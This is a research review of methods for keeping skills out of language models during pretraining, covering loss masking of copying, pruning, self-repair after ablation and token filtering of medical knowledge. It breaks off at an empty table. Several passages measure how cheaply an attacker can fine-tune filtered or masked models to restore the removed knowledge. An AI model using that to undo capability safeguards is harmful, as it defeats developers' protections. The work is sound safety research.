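The random mask shows that training on less text doesn't explain HAPAX's results. It left about two thirds of the repeated pairs in the loss, and the model copied as well as if nothing had been masked. The skill stops forming properly at some point between keeping two thirds of those pairs and keeping none, but no one has measured where. A mask that missed only 1% of the positions HAPAX covers would still leave 132 million examples of successful copying in this training run. Errors of that size are hard to avoid for a subject like medicine, where a classifier chooses what to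 mask.

Şahin and colleagues report that by the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's and the stricter variant's was 89% below. These figures suggest that copying partly returned after step 5,000, with the mask still in place. If the ordinary model was still near 94%, HAPAX finished at about 32%, or 28% if the gap is in percentage points, which is more than double its earlier 13.3%. On the same assumption, the stricter variant finished between 5% and 10%. HAPAX's rise would be smaller if the ordinary model had become worse at copying in the meantime, which is possible because its strongest induction heads weaken after their early peak. Either way, the 13.3% figure alone would make the method look more effective than it was.

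The HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated Wikipedia passages rose early in training and then declined. The early rise also occurred when the passages weren't repeated, so it came from the model's growing knowledge of English rather than from copying.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point, most of them in a sudden early spike. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it developed gradually over about 1,800 steps.

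Some of the remaining heads find the token that came next last time but lower its probability, as one would expect from a loss in which that token is never correct. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced the output of each in turn with its average over 10,000 ordinary texts. If the token's probability fell, the head had been helping to promote it; if the probability rose, the head had been hindering. Six of the ten heads were hindering in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the ordinary model.

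This makes the low exam score harder to interpret. A network would fail the exam if it couldn't identify the next token, but also if it identified the token and then lowered its probability. In the second case, the network still has much of the skill and may need only a small change to use it.

### What the model kept and what it lost

To see whether other kinds of in-context learning survived, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 34 tasks in which the answer is not part of the question. Each prompt shows five solved examples and then a new question, for instance five countries with their capitals and then a sixth country. On average the HAPAX model got 19.5% right and the ordinary model 20.6%.

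That comparison is flawed because the answer appears in the examples for some tasks. One task asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers, so a model can often answer correctly by repeating one it has just read. Şahin and colleagues therefore reran every task with the correct answer kept out of the examples.

| Kind of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
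|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating single words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence classification (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On the instrument task, the ordinary model's score fell from 23.9% to 0.0% once the answer was missing from the examples, because it had been copying. The HAPAX model's score rose slightly, from 1.4% to 3.5%.

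Withholding the answer from the examples also biases the test, this time in HAPAX's favour. In a task with two possible answers, all five examples then show the wrong one, so a model that tends to avoid repetition will favour the right one whether or not it can do the task. When the answer was withheld, the HAPAX model's score on classifying a sentence's sentiment rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, and that of a larger HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. Since the examples had become less informative, much of the gain probably came from avoiding the answers they showed.

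The translation and word-form rows are the most trustworthy, because answers there almost never recur and the two conditions agree. HAPAX is ahead in both. It is also ahead overall without the three classification tasks, by 20.4% to 18.8% with the standard examples and by 22.5% to 16.1% with the answer kept out. The accuracies are low, as expected for small models with little training, but they are not evidence that a model needs strong induction heads to learn from examples. Other heads known to matter for such tasks, which carry information about what the task is, still formed in the HAPAX model and affected its answers.

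One likely reason the HAPAX model does better with a third of its training signal gone is that small models repeat themselves too much. GPT-4o-mini rated 84% of the ordinary model's passages as not fluent, and the examples show the ordinary model falling into loops early on. The HAPAX model did considerably better.

The HAPAX model lost accuracy on tasks where the answer has to be taken from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested 28 extraction tasks, and HAPAX was significantly better on just one. When the task was to name the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. Accuracy at finding people's names in a news sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. On SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying paragraph, it fell from 14.5% to 5.4%. A developer who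 wanted to stop a model from copying would still want it to be able to quote from a document, but both abilities use the same circuit.

The drop in classification with standard examples, from 39.2% to 9.4%, is partly a loss of the same kind. To classify, the model has to answer with one of the labels it has been shown, and HAPAX made it less likely to do so. It may still be able to tell a happy sentence from an unhappy one.

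The stricter mask did much more damage. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, and to 12.8% with the answer kept out, and the model got nothing right on the sentiment task. Şahin and colleagues argue that the model was not simply undertrained, since it still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, against 29.6% for the ordinary model, and was better at translation (7.9% against 4.3%). That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the mask targets copying, but it doesn't make the mask more attractive to use, because each further cut in copying came with larger losses elsewhere.

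Masking also changes a common measure of in-context learning, the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In ordinary training the measure rises sharply when induction heads form. In HAPAX it stays near zero and then turns negative, meaning that loss is higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. This happens because later tokens are more often repeats, which the HAPAX model predicts poorly. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary and HAPAX models improved with context about equally, and neither showed a sudden jump. The original measure had mostly reflected copying, so using it to judge a mask would greatly overstate what HAPAX destroyed.

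### Choosing tokens by their effect on the heads

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came closer to eliminating induction heads, but in a much smaller model. It has 3 million parameters and two attention layers of eight heads each, without the MLP layers that a normal language model has between its attention layers. They chose what to mask by measuring which tokens the heads respond to, instead of writing a rule for repetition.

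They began with a trained model and estimated how each head would respond if a particular token counted slightly more in training. To do so, they perturbed the weights of one head many times while holding the rest of the network fixed. Each time, they recorded the loss on the whole training distribution, $L$, and the loss on the token in question, $\ell$. The head's *susceptibility* to that token is

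$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L - L^*,\; \ell - L\big)$$

where $L^*$ is the loss before any perturbation. With sixteen heads, every token in the text gets sixteen such numbers.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first direction accounted for about 96% of the variation and the second for only about 2%, but the second was the useful one because tokens that continue a repeated sequence had strongly negative scores on it. In an abstract about an enzyme, rare biological terms had the most negative scores, starting from their second appearance.

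Wang and Murfet turned the scores into weights on the loss. Tokens with scores below −2 got a weight of 0 and tokens with scores above 0 got a weight of 1. Between those scores the weight rose linearly, so a score of −1 gave a weight of 0.5. They retrained the model from scratch with these weights, using four random seeds, and almost no induction heads formed. Models trained with normal weights typically developed one and sometimes two. When the researchers gave the same tokens four times the normal weight, the heads appeared sooner and there were often three.

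The mask had side effects. Previous-token heads were also weaker, and the models' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets shifted somewhat. On the original text, the masked model had the highest loss of all the versions, and the gap opened at about the time induction heads would normally have formed. Scoring enough tokens took about 7.7 billion passes through the network, roughly 500 times the compute used to train it. Like the stricter version of HAPAX, the method depended on a model that already had the skill.

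### Why one mask worked better than the other

The results may be closer than they look, because the two teams reported different measures. Wang and Murfet measured prefix matching and previous-token attention, but not how often the model copied correctly. HAPAX also did well on that kind of measure, with one strong head instead of twelve. Its weakness showed up in the copying test, which was not run on the smaller model.

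Model size is another possible explanation. A two-layer model can build the circuit in only one way, with a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. The HAPAX model has 128 heads, which allow many possible pairings. If training discourages one pairing, a weaker version of the circuit can remain in another.

The choice of tokens probably matters too. Wang and Murfet selected tokens by their effect on the heads, so their mask could catch near-repeats that the HAPAX rule misses. Their mask also weakened the previous-token heads, which form the first step of the circuit. HAPAX has no particular effect on these heads, which a network also needs for other purposes. The stricter version of HAPAX offers some evidence that token choice matters, since it widened the mask on the same architecture and cut copying much further. But it also removed far more of the training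 signal, and Wang and Murfet's success in a tiny model doesn't show that their selection would do better at a billion parameters. Comparing the two methods properly would require training the same model with each mask and running the same tests.

Şahin and colleagues repeated their experiment with two further random seeds, for 18,000 steps each and on different hardware. The ordinary models had 8 and 9 heads above 80% on prefix matching, and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2, so the effect on the heads is not an accident of one run. Accuracy on tasks with the answer kept out stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until step 3,000, then rose in both together. The copying percentages come from the main run, however, so it isn't clear how much they would vary between runs.

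The results were similar for the larger model, which had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 52.4 billion tokens. HAPAX again made the model worse at repeating sequences and at all 28 extraction tasks, while its average on the other 34 tasks was 25.2%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary training. On some extraction tasks the damage was milder than in the smaller model. For example, the larger HAPAX model named the first of three words 32.6% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the smaller one. Two model sizes are too few to show whether copying becomes harder to suppress as models grow.

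Neither team tried to retrain the skill, but there is reason to think it would be easy. In the two extra runs with ordinary training, the measure of in-context learning that tracks copying peaked at about step 1,600. At the main run's rate of about 2.1 million tokens per step, that is about 3.4 billion tokens, or 8% of the training run, and those runs started from an untrained network. A HAPAX model can already model English and has at least one head that finds the right token, so retraining may only need to remove the suppression of that token. Any long stretch of ordinary text would provide training examples, since nearly a third of its tokens are examples of successful copying.

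## How a blocked skill returns through other circuits

Şahin and colleagues turned to loss masking after they tried to suppress induction heads directly and the models learned to copy anyway. Similarly, if a developer blocks the circuit behind a dangerous skill but leaves the training text alone, the model might still learn the skill through other circuits.

Three processes that are often confused can defeat such a plan. During training, a network can form a different circuit from the one the developer blocked. In a finished network, other components can compensate for a disabled one immediately, without any change to the weights. Further training can also restore a skill that was removed. For a loss mask applied throughout pretraining, the main risks are alternative circuits and, later, relearning. Immediate compensation is mostly a problem for people who study or edit finished models, because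 a component can replace another only if it has already learned a similar function during training.

### Penalising the attention pattern

When "Captain" comes up again in a story that began "Captain Varga left early", an induction head attends to "Varga", the word that followed last time. Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for this prefix-matching pattern to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pm}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h)$$

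The network has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

They first computed the scores on repeated sequences of random tokens, which they ran through the network alongside the training text. The network overfitted to those sequences but still showed the pattern and copied in natural language. Anyone who monitored only the scores on the random sequences would have thought the penalty had worked.

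They then applied the penalty to the pattern as measured on the training text itself, at the positions that HAPAX masks. This lowered prefix matching on both random and natural sequences, but the model still learned to copy random sequences at both reported penalty strengths. Its heads were attending one position away from where the penalty applied, which in the example means attending to "left" instead of "Varga".

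Reading from a neighbouring position can work because each position collects information about the tokens before it. A previous-token head has already copied "Varga" to the position of "left", where a later head can read it. The later head also needs the information that "Captain" was two places back, which another head could supply in the same way. Şahin and colleagues show the shifted attention but don't trace the circuit in this detail. If this explanation is right, penalising the neighbouring position as well might only move the reading one place further along.

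### Resetting the heads

In a model with 160 million parameters, Şahin and colleagues replaced a head's weights with random ones whenever its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. By the end of training, the model had about three times as many heads scoring above 0.25 as an ordinary model, so heads that don't normally do this job can learn it. The model didn't necessarily copy three times as well, because the resets stopped any head from becoming strong.

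Another experiment reset the optimiser state for those heads, which is the running averages of past gradients that the training program uses to set the size of its updates. Training then got stuck, and prefix-matching scores rose in every head.

Resetting a head leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including the parts that feed the head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) measures how much those parts matter. The researchers trained new models starting from the weights of a "donor" model already trained on English, which gave them a lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than a model without a donor. They then replaced parts of the donor with random weights to see how much of this advantage remained.

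| Parts replaced with random weights | Share of the donor's advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| Six random heads | 97% |
| Four induction heads | 71% |
| Four induction heads and two previous-token heads | 59% |
| First layer and six random heads | 28% |
| First layer, four induction heads and two previous-token heads | 6% |

Removing only the induction heads left most of the advantage in place. Eliminating nearly all of it also required replacing the first layer, which any model needs for much more than copying.

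The set of heads that perform induction also changes without any intervention. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three published models through ordinary pretraining and identified the induction heads anew at each checkpoint. Induction appeared after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B. The models kept the ability from then on, but some of the dominant early heads lost the pattern and others developed it later, so the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third. A developer who identified the heads early in training and blocked only those would therefore miss many of the heads that do the copying at the end.

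### Changing the incentive instead

Şahin and colleagues compare these failures to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and conclude that changing what training rewards is better than forbidding a particular mechanism. The penalties and resets had left the ordinary loss in place, so any circuit that could copy without triggering the penalty would still lower the loss. Masking suppressed copying far better, and when Wang and Murfet changed the incentive in a much smaller model, almost no induction heads formed.

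This is good evidence for the conclusion, but the HAPAX mask withdraws a reward and also still penalises wrong copying, whichever circuit does it. A head therefore gains nothing by reading from a neighbouring position instead. The experiments suggest that acting on the model's predictions works better than acting on its attention, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the missing reward and how much from the penalty. A mask on medical words discourages medical predictions much less precisely, so it may not suppress alternative circuits as well. It also isn't clear whether adding an attention penalty to a mask would help, since Şahin and colleagues report no run that combined them.

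Some copying survived even though masking changed the incentive. Near-repeats that the mask misses probably explain part of this. Another likely reason is that training builds parts of the copying circuit for other purposes.

### Parts that are useful for other things

A previous-token head, the first step of the copying circuit, also helps a network join pieces of words. If the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", the model has to combine the pieces before it can treat them as the name of a bird, even if the word occurs only once. Previous-token heads therefore remain useful when training no longer rewards copying.

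Şahin and colleagues tested whether such information is enough to produce prefix matching. They took an ordinary model at step 5,000, when its fourth layer contained a previous-token head but neither that layer nor any earlier one contained a strong induction head. They copied the fourth layer's output into the same network before training, when all its weights were random. The highest prefix-matching score among heads in the untrained later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

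With random weights, some heads will happen to respond slightly more than others when the current token matches a record of an earlier one. These heads have a small advantage once a trained layer supplies those records. The ordinary model and the HAPAX model started from the same random weights. The heads that responded most ranked among the top five in the finished ordinary model, and two of the top three heads in the finished HAPAX model had also responded.

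A score of 0.122 is far below the 0.8 threshold that Şahin and colleagues use to count strong heads, so most of a strong head's score must come from training. They also transplanted the output of the whole layer, which carries much more than the identity of the previous token. The result makes it plausible that some prefix matching arises without any reward for copying, but it can't explain the one strong head in the HAPAX model.

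*What Survives the Reset* also casts doubt on how much a head's random starting weights matter. One of its donors had learned an artificial language of brackets and had no induction heads. In training runs that started from this donor, induction heads formed in different places each time, 19 in all. But when the donor already had an induction circuit, the new model reused it in almost the same heads in every run. Favorable starting weights may help a head, but they don't determine which heads end up copying. An existing circuit is much more persistent, which is a reason to apply a mask from the first step instead of adding it to a model that can already copy.

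Removing the shared parts would hurt performance on in-context tasks. Switching off just the two strongest previous-token heads in the ordinary model reduced its accuracy on these tasks to nearly zero. The HAPAX model lost less accuracy, and the model trained with the stricter mask lost even less, apparently because they distribute the computation across more heads.

### Copying meanings instead of tokens

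Models can also copy a text by its meaning, which doesn't require getting each token right. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated two groups of attention heads by what they help the model predict.

Researchers gave the model a random sequence followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and then repeated the sequence up to the word's first token. In a second prompt, they changed the first half so that there was nothing to copy. They moved the output of one head at a time from the intact prompt to the changed one, at the position just before the word, and checked which probabilities rose. Token heads raised the probability of the next token. Concept heads raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, which suggests that they carried the whole word. The two groups overlapped little. Token heads attended to the next token, while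 concept heads attended to the end of the next word.

Switching off either the token heads or the concept heads in Llama-2-7b left its copying of English word lists intact, so either set of heads was enough to copy familiar words. Switching off the token heads ruined its copying of nonsense sequences, while switching off the concept heads damaged its translation and its production of synonyms and antonyms.

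With 32 token heads switched off, the model paraphrased whole sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b, given the same treatment and asked to copy a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. Results were similar in OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b, which belongs to the model family whose design Şahin and colleagues used.

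A developer who only wants to stop a model from reciting a text word for word might accept a paraphrase, but one who wants to withhold the content would consider it a failure. An exact-match test wouldn't detect this failure. The random-token exam wouldn't either, because random sequences have no meaning for a concept head to copy.

HAPAX models develop concept heads, with scores much like those of ordinary models, but these heads didn't restore performance on tasks where the answer has to come from the prompt. This is less surprising given that the mask excludes the later pieces of a repeated word from the loss. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues disabled heads in trained models, where ordinary training had already rewarded both routes.

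### Compensation without any training

Switching off part of a trained network often does less damage than researchers expect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how strongly each later layer pushed the model towards its original answer.

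A later attention layer raised the leading answer's logit more than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, but they never restored all of it. The model had trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout had been suggested as an explanation because it might teach a network to keep spares. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of partial repair for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B.

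*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identified which components compensate when others are removed from GPT-2 Small. It used a standard test sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name, but removing them cut the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these backup heads at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

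Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. They therefore looked for backups by measuring how much more each head mattered after the main heads were removed. In eight other models, this method found useful additions to the known induction heads. Its choices beat random ones in all eight models and beat the next-strongest induction heads in five.

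These backups may not be waiting to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time and stop when it falls silent. Their main experiments asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of that signal from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, its value for the opposite statement. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ changed almost in a straight line:

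$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the signal is zero, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. With made-up values of 1 and −3, the component contributes −2 when the signal is normal, which opposes the verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes 1. Its response to the signal hasn't changed, even though it now appears to compensate for the signal's absence.

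Of the 81 components tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. On the GPT-2 test with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the straight-line rule were counterweights. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured were also active before anyone removed the main heads, which fits this account. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in the four larger models and read the answer from a single token, so their rule may not explain compensation in longer text.

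Neither account describes how a network could recover a skill it never learned. But compensation makes some tests of a masked model harder to interpret, because a suspected circuit may be important even if switching it off hardly changes the model's behaviour. The reverse problem could arise in HAPAX, where some of the remaining prefix-matching heads work against copying. Şahin and colleagues switched these heads off only one at a time, and switching them all off together might restore more copying without any retraining.

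### Relearning after pruning

Pruning permanently removes part of a trained network, but retraining can rebuild the lost skill. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small models to label names in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the models on the labelling task.

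DistilBERT is a model with 66 million parameters. Its F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its labels are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. Neurons in earlier layers took over much of the name recognition. Those that came to respond to location names had often responded to something similar before, and they still responded to it to some extent.

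The experiment is less clear as a test of removing one concept. The score of 0.034 covers every kind of name, so the pruning had ruined performance on the whole task. In a second model, DistilGPT2, removing the chosen neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The chosen neurons were evidently not the most important ones for that model's performance. Retraining also used labelled examples of the same skill, so the recovery combines what the network had kept with what it relearned from the examples.

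Later work on larger models found less complete recovery. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters regained part of their ability in mathematics and programming after fine-tuning. Models that had lost fewer neurons generally recovered better, but the smaller model did better at programming after losing 10% or 15% than after losing 5%.

The text used for retraining also affects which skills return. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning on a small collection of Wikipedia articles restored general next-word prediction well but helped much less with answering factual questions. Almost any text gives practice in predicting ordinary language, but it may not contain a particular lost fact. Nearly all text also repeats itself, so it gives practice in copying too. A medical fact should be harder to restore by accident, but an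 attacker can deliberately retrain the model on medical text.

A pruned model once had the skill, and neurons with related roles may help it relearn quickly. A masked model was never trained to produce text from the forget domain, but it received that text as input and may have formed related representations. It could therefore learn the skill faster than a model trained without that text, which is a reason to compare loss masking with token removal on the same subject.

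## Masking the tokens of a whole subject

Rathi and Radford made that comparison for medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, trying to keep out medical knowledge but not biology or anything else. At each size they trained one model on the unfiltered text, one without the medical documents, one with the loss masked on medical tokens, and one with the medical tokens removed.

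They counted only clinical knowledge as medical: symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, devices, human physiology, disease and medical genetics. They classed biochemistry with no medical purpose as non-medical, along with public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and wellness. Ordinary training could therefore still teach a treated model a good deal that a layperson would call medicine.

### Deciding which tokens are medical

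A word list can't reliably pick out the tokens of a subject, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford needed a large set of tokens labelled in context, and they got the labels from a sparse autoencoder. This network is trained to express a language model's internal state as a combination of a few features, called latents, chosen from a large dictionary. Many latents respond to a recognisable theme. For example, one in the autoencoder they used responds to research on a drug called Galafold.

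The labelling had three steps.

1. They took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with about 16,000 latents. One Claude model wrote a description of each latent and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping latents whose descriptions fitted badly, they had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these latents responded far more strongly than usual, by four standard deviations or more. Asking for two guards against wrong descriptions, and against general health latents that also respond to biochemistry.
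3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical latent responded at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels only to train a smaller classifier. It has two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a linear classifier that uses the internal states of both to score how medical each token is. Reading right to left matters because the words that determine the meaning of "virus" may come after it.

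With two 224-million-parameter models, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. ModernBERT-large, an off-the-shelf model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. A pair of 61-million-parameter models reached 0.880, so size wasn't the main reason the classifier scored higher.

Medical text was spread thinly over the corpus. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical tokens in most of the documents it kept.

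### Two treatments of the same labels

The last step is to choose a threshold on the classifier's score and treat every token that scores above it. The table shows an invented sentence in which the classifier has flagged "inserted the catheter".

| Treatment | What the model reads | Predictions left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The nurse inserted the catheter and smiled | none |
| Loss masking | The nurse inserted the catheter and smiled | "inserted", "the", "catheter" |
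| Token removal | The nurse (hidden) (hidden) (hidden) and smiled | the same three |

Any difference between the resulting models must therefore come from whether the medical words were visible to them. This comparison is cleaner than comparing either treatment with document filtering, which also discards non-medical text.

Rathi and Radford use "token filtering" to mean both loss masking and removal, and some of their results don't separate the two. This has made it easy to credit masking with results from removal. The best-known result, a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in their largest models, is for removal. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. At the same compute, masking and removal both left a higher loss on medical text than document filtering did, so masking must also have slowed learning more than 30-fold.

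### Why the slowdown grows

The slowdown grew with model size, and the reason lies in the slopes of the loss curves. Suppose that the medical loss of untreated models falls with compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$, and that of treated models as $bC^{-\beta}$. To find how much compute $C_b$ an untreated model needs for the same loss, set the two equal:

$$aC_b^{-\alpha} = bC^{-\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C}{C_b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

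Rathi and Radford found that the curves for treated models were flatter, so $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and the last exponent is positive. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundred times more compute would raise the slowdown tenfold. A treated model still gets better at medical text as it grows, but more slowly than an untreated one.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss makes masking look more effective than it is. The problem may get worse with scale, because larger models train for longer and the output biases of masked words have more time to fall. Part of the growing slowdown could then come from these biases rather than from a growing gap in medical knowledge. A calibration like the one Shilov and colleagues used would help to separate the two effects.

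### Exams, open questions and biology

Multiple-choice exams avoid most of this problem. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. But these exams are of little use for distinguishing masking from removal, because a model that is already guessing can't be expected to score any lower.

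Rathi and Radford also gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models chat training and asked them open questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions people type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. According to their chart caption, token filtering cut the share of correct answers by a factor of up to 20, and the shares of relevant and coherent answers by a factor of 3. The test was lenient, since the grader could mark an answer correct if it was true but didn't address the question. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

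The paper prints every model's answers to five randomly chosen questions. One was how adults get botulism. The untreated model gave contaminated food as the cause. The document-filtered model also gave food as the cause but got the details wrong. The masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the removal model's answer involved cell division.

In other answers, the masked model seems to have picked up some medical associations. It linked lung cancer to smoking, called Covid a virus, and recommended exercise and less sugar against diabetes. The removal model did none of these things, but it gave a better answer about arterial blood clots, linking them to poor blood flow, while the masked model called them an infection. Five questions are too few to support a conclusion, and a model could have learned all of these associations from the public health and wellness pages that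 the treatments left unchanged. Still, one would expect such associations from a model that had read about diseases without being trained to write about them.

Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering tokens reduces a model's medical ability as much as filtering documents does, with less harm to its other abilities.

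A later experiment doesn't clearly confirm this. Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt much of the set-up with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, including document filtering and token removal but not loss masking. They measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In their largest model, token removal raised this loss by 3.04 for medicine and 1.01 for biology, compared with an untreated model. Document filtering raised it by 1.27 and 0.44. With both methods, the loss for biology rose about a third as much as the loss for medicine, and the two methods also had similar ratios at the smaller sizes. Token removal therefore had a much stronger effect but was no more selective on this measure. It may still be the better choice for someone who wants to reduce a model's knowledge of medicine that much, since a document filter would have to discard far more text to do so.

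### Reversing the two treatments

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed articles each model needed to catch up with the untreated one. They also trained a model on everything and then applied the unlearning method RMU to it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the amounts of fine-tuning needed were in these proportions:

| Treatment | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
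| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Reversing masking took roughly a quarter of the effort of reversing removal, and only twice the effort of reversing document filtering. This is the most damaging result for masking a whole subject. A developer who releases the weights gets most of the benefit only by removing the words from the model's input.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model forms useful representations of masked words because it can still read them. This would explain why the masked model needs little fine-tuning to relearn medicine. When fine-tuning starts, it can already use "catheter" as context and mainly has to learn when to write it, while the removal model has to learn both. The output biases are a weaker explanation. A few steps of fine-tuning should be enough to make medical words likely again, but the removal model was never trained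 to predict those words either and should have much the same biases.

An experiment with deliberate errors gives further evidence that models learn from tokens they never have to predict. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the tokens in web text with wrong but plausible ones and trained GPT-2-large on the result. They then masked the loss at exactly the corrupted positions, which should have undone much of the harm if it had come from learning to predict the wrong tokens. Instead, the masked model ended up slightly worse than the unmasked one.

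In a second model, SmolLM2, the mask made almost no difference. When Yuan and colleagues kept every prediction in the loss and instead added a flag to the input at each wrong word, they undid about 40% of the damage in both models. The mask also removed a tenth of the training signal, which may be why GPT-2-large got worse. The experiment doesn't measure how much medicine a masked model learns, because wrong words mislead the model about what comes next, whereas medical words inform it. But in both cases the masked words stay in the input, where they can still affect what the model learns from predicting the other words.

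### How well the relearning result holds up

Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage for token removal over document filtering than Rathi and Radford did. Rathi and Radford's models needed almost nine times as much fine-tuning after token removal as after document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi's needed between 1.26 and 2.16 times as much. The ratio was highest in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, and Rathi and Radford's figure comes from a model nearly twice that size, so scale may explain part of the difference.

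The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, is another candidate. Rathi and Radford used AdamW, while Glarou and Jaggi mostly used the newer Muon. At 113 million parameters, a document-filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens to catch up when both pretraining and fine-tuning used AdamW, but about half as many, 0.13 million, when both used Muon.

Glarou and Jaggi trained no masked model, so the only evidence for the fourfold difference between masking and removal is still Rathi and Radford's experiment. If that difference held in Glarou and Jaggi's newer set-up, masking would be easier to reverse than plain document filtering, because removal is only about twice as hard to reverse as document filtering there. Developers would then lose one of the main reasons to prefer masking to deleting the documents.

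The newer experiment also shows that a model can match an untreated model's loss on PubMed articles without recovering its medical knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the 521-million-parameter model with token removal had a loss on correct medical answers 2.64 above the untreated model's. After 0.18 million tokens of fine-tuning, its PubMed loss had caught up, but its loss on correct medical answers was still 2.34 above, which means it gave each token of the right answer about a tenth of the probability that the untreated model did. Some of this gap may reflect the switch from articles to questions, as the loss on general questions rose a little too, but most of it looks like missing medical knowledge. An attacker who wants a model that can answer medical questions would therefore need more training than it takes to match the PubMed loss. It would be useful to know whether this also holds for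 a masked model, which starts with more medical knowledge.

### Teaching the models to refuse

A developer may want a model that is ignorant of a subject and also declines to discuss it, instead of making things up. But a model that knows no medicine could have trouble recognising a medical question. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse questions from HealthSearchQA and answer ordinary Alpaca requests, then tried new questions from both sets.

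| Treatment | New medical questions | New ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
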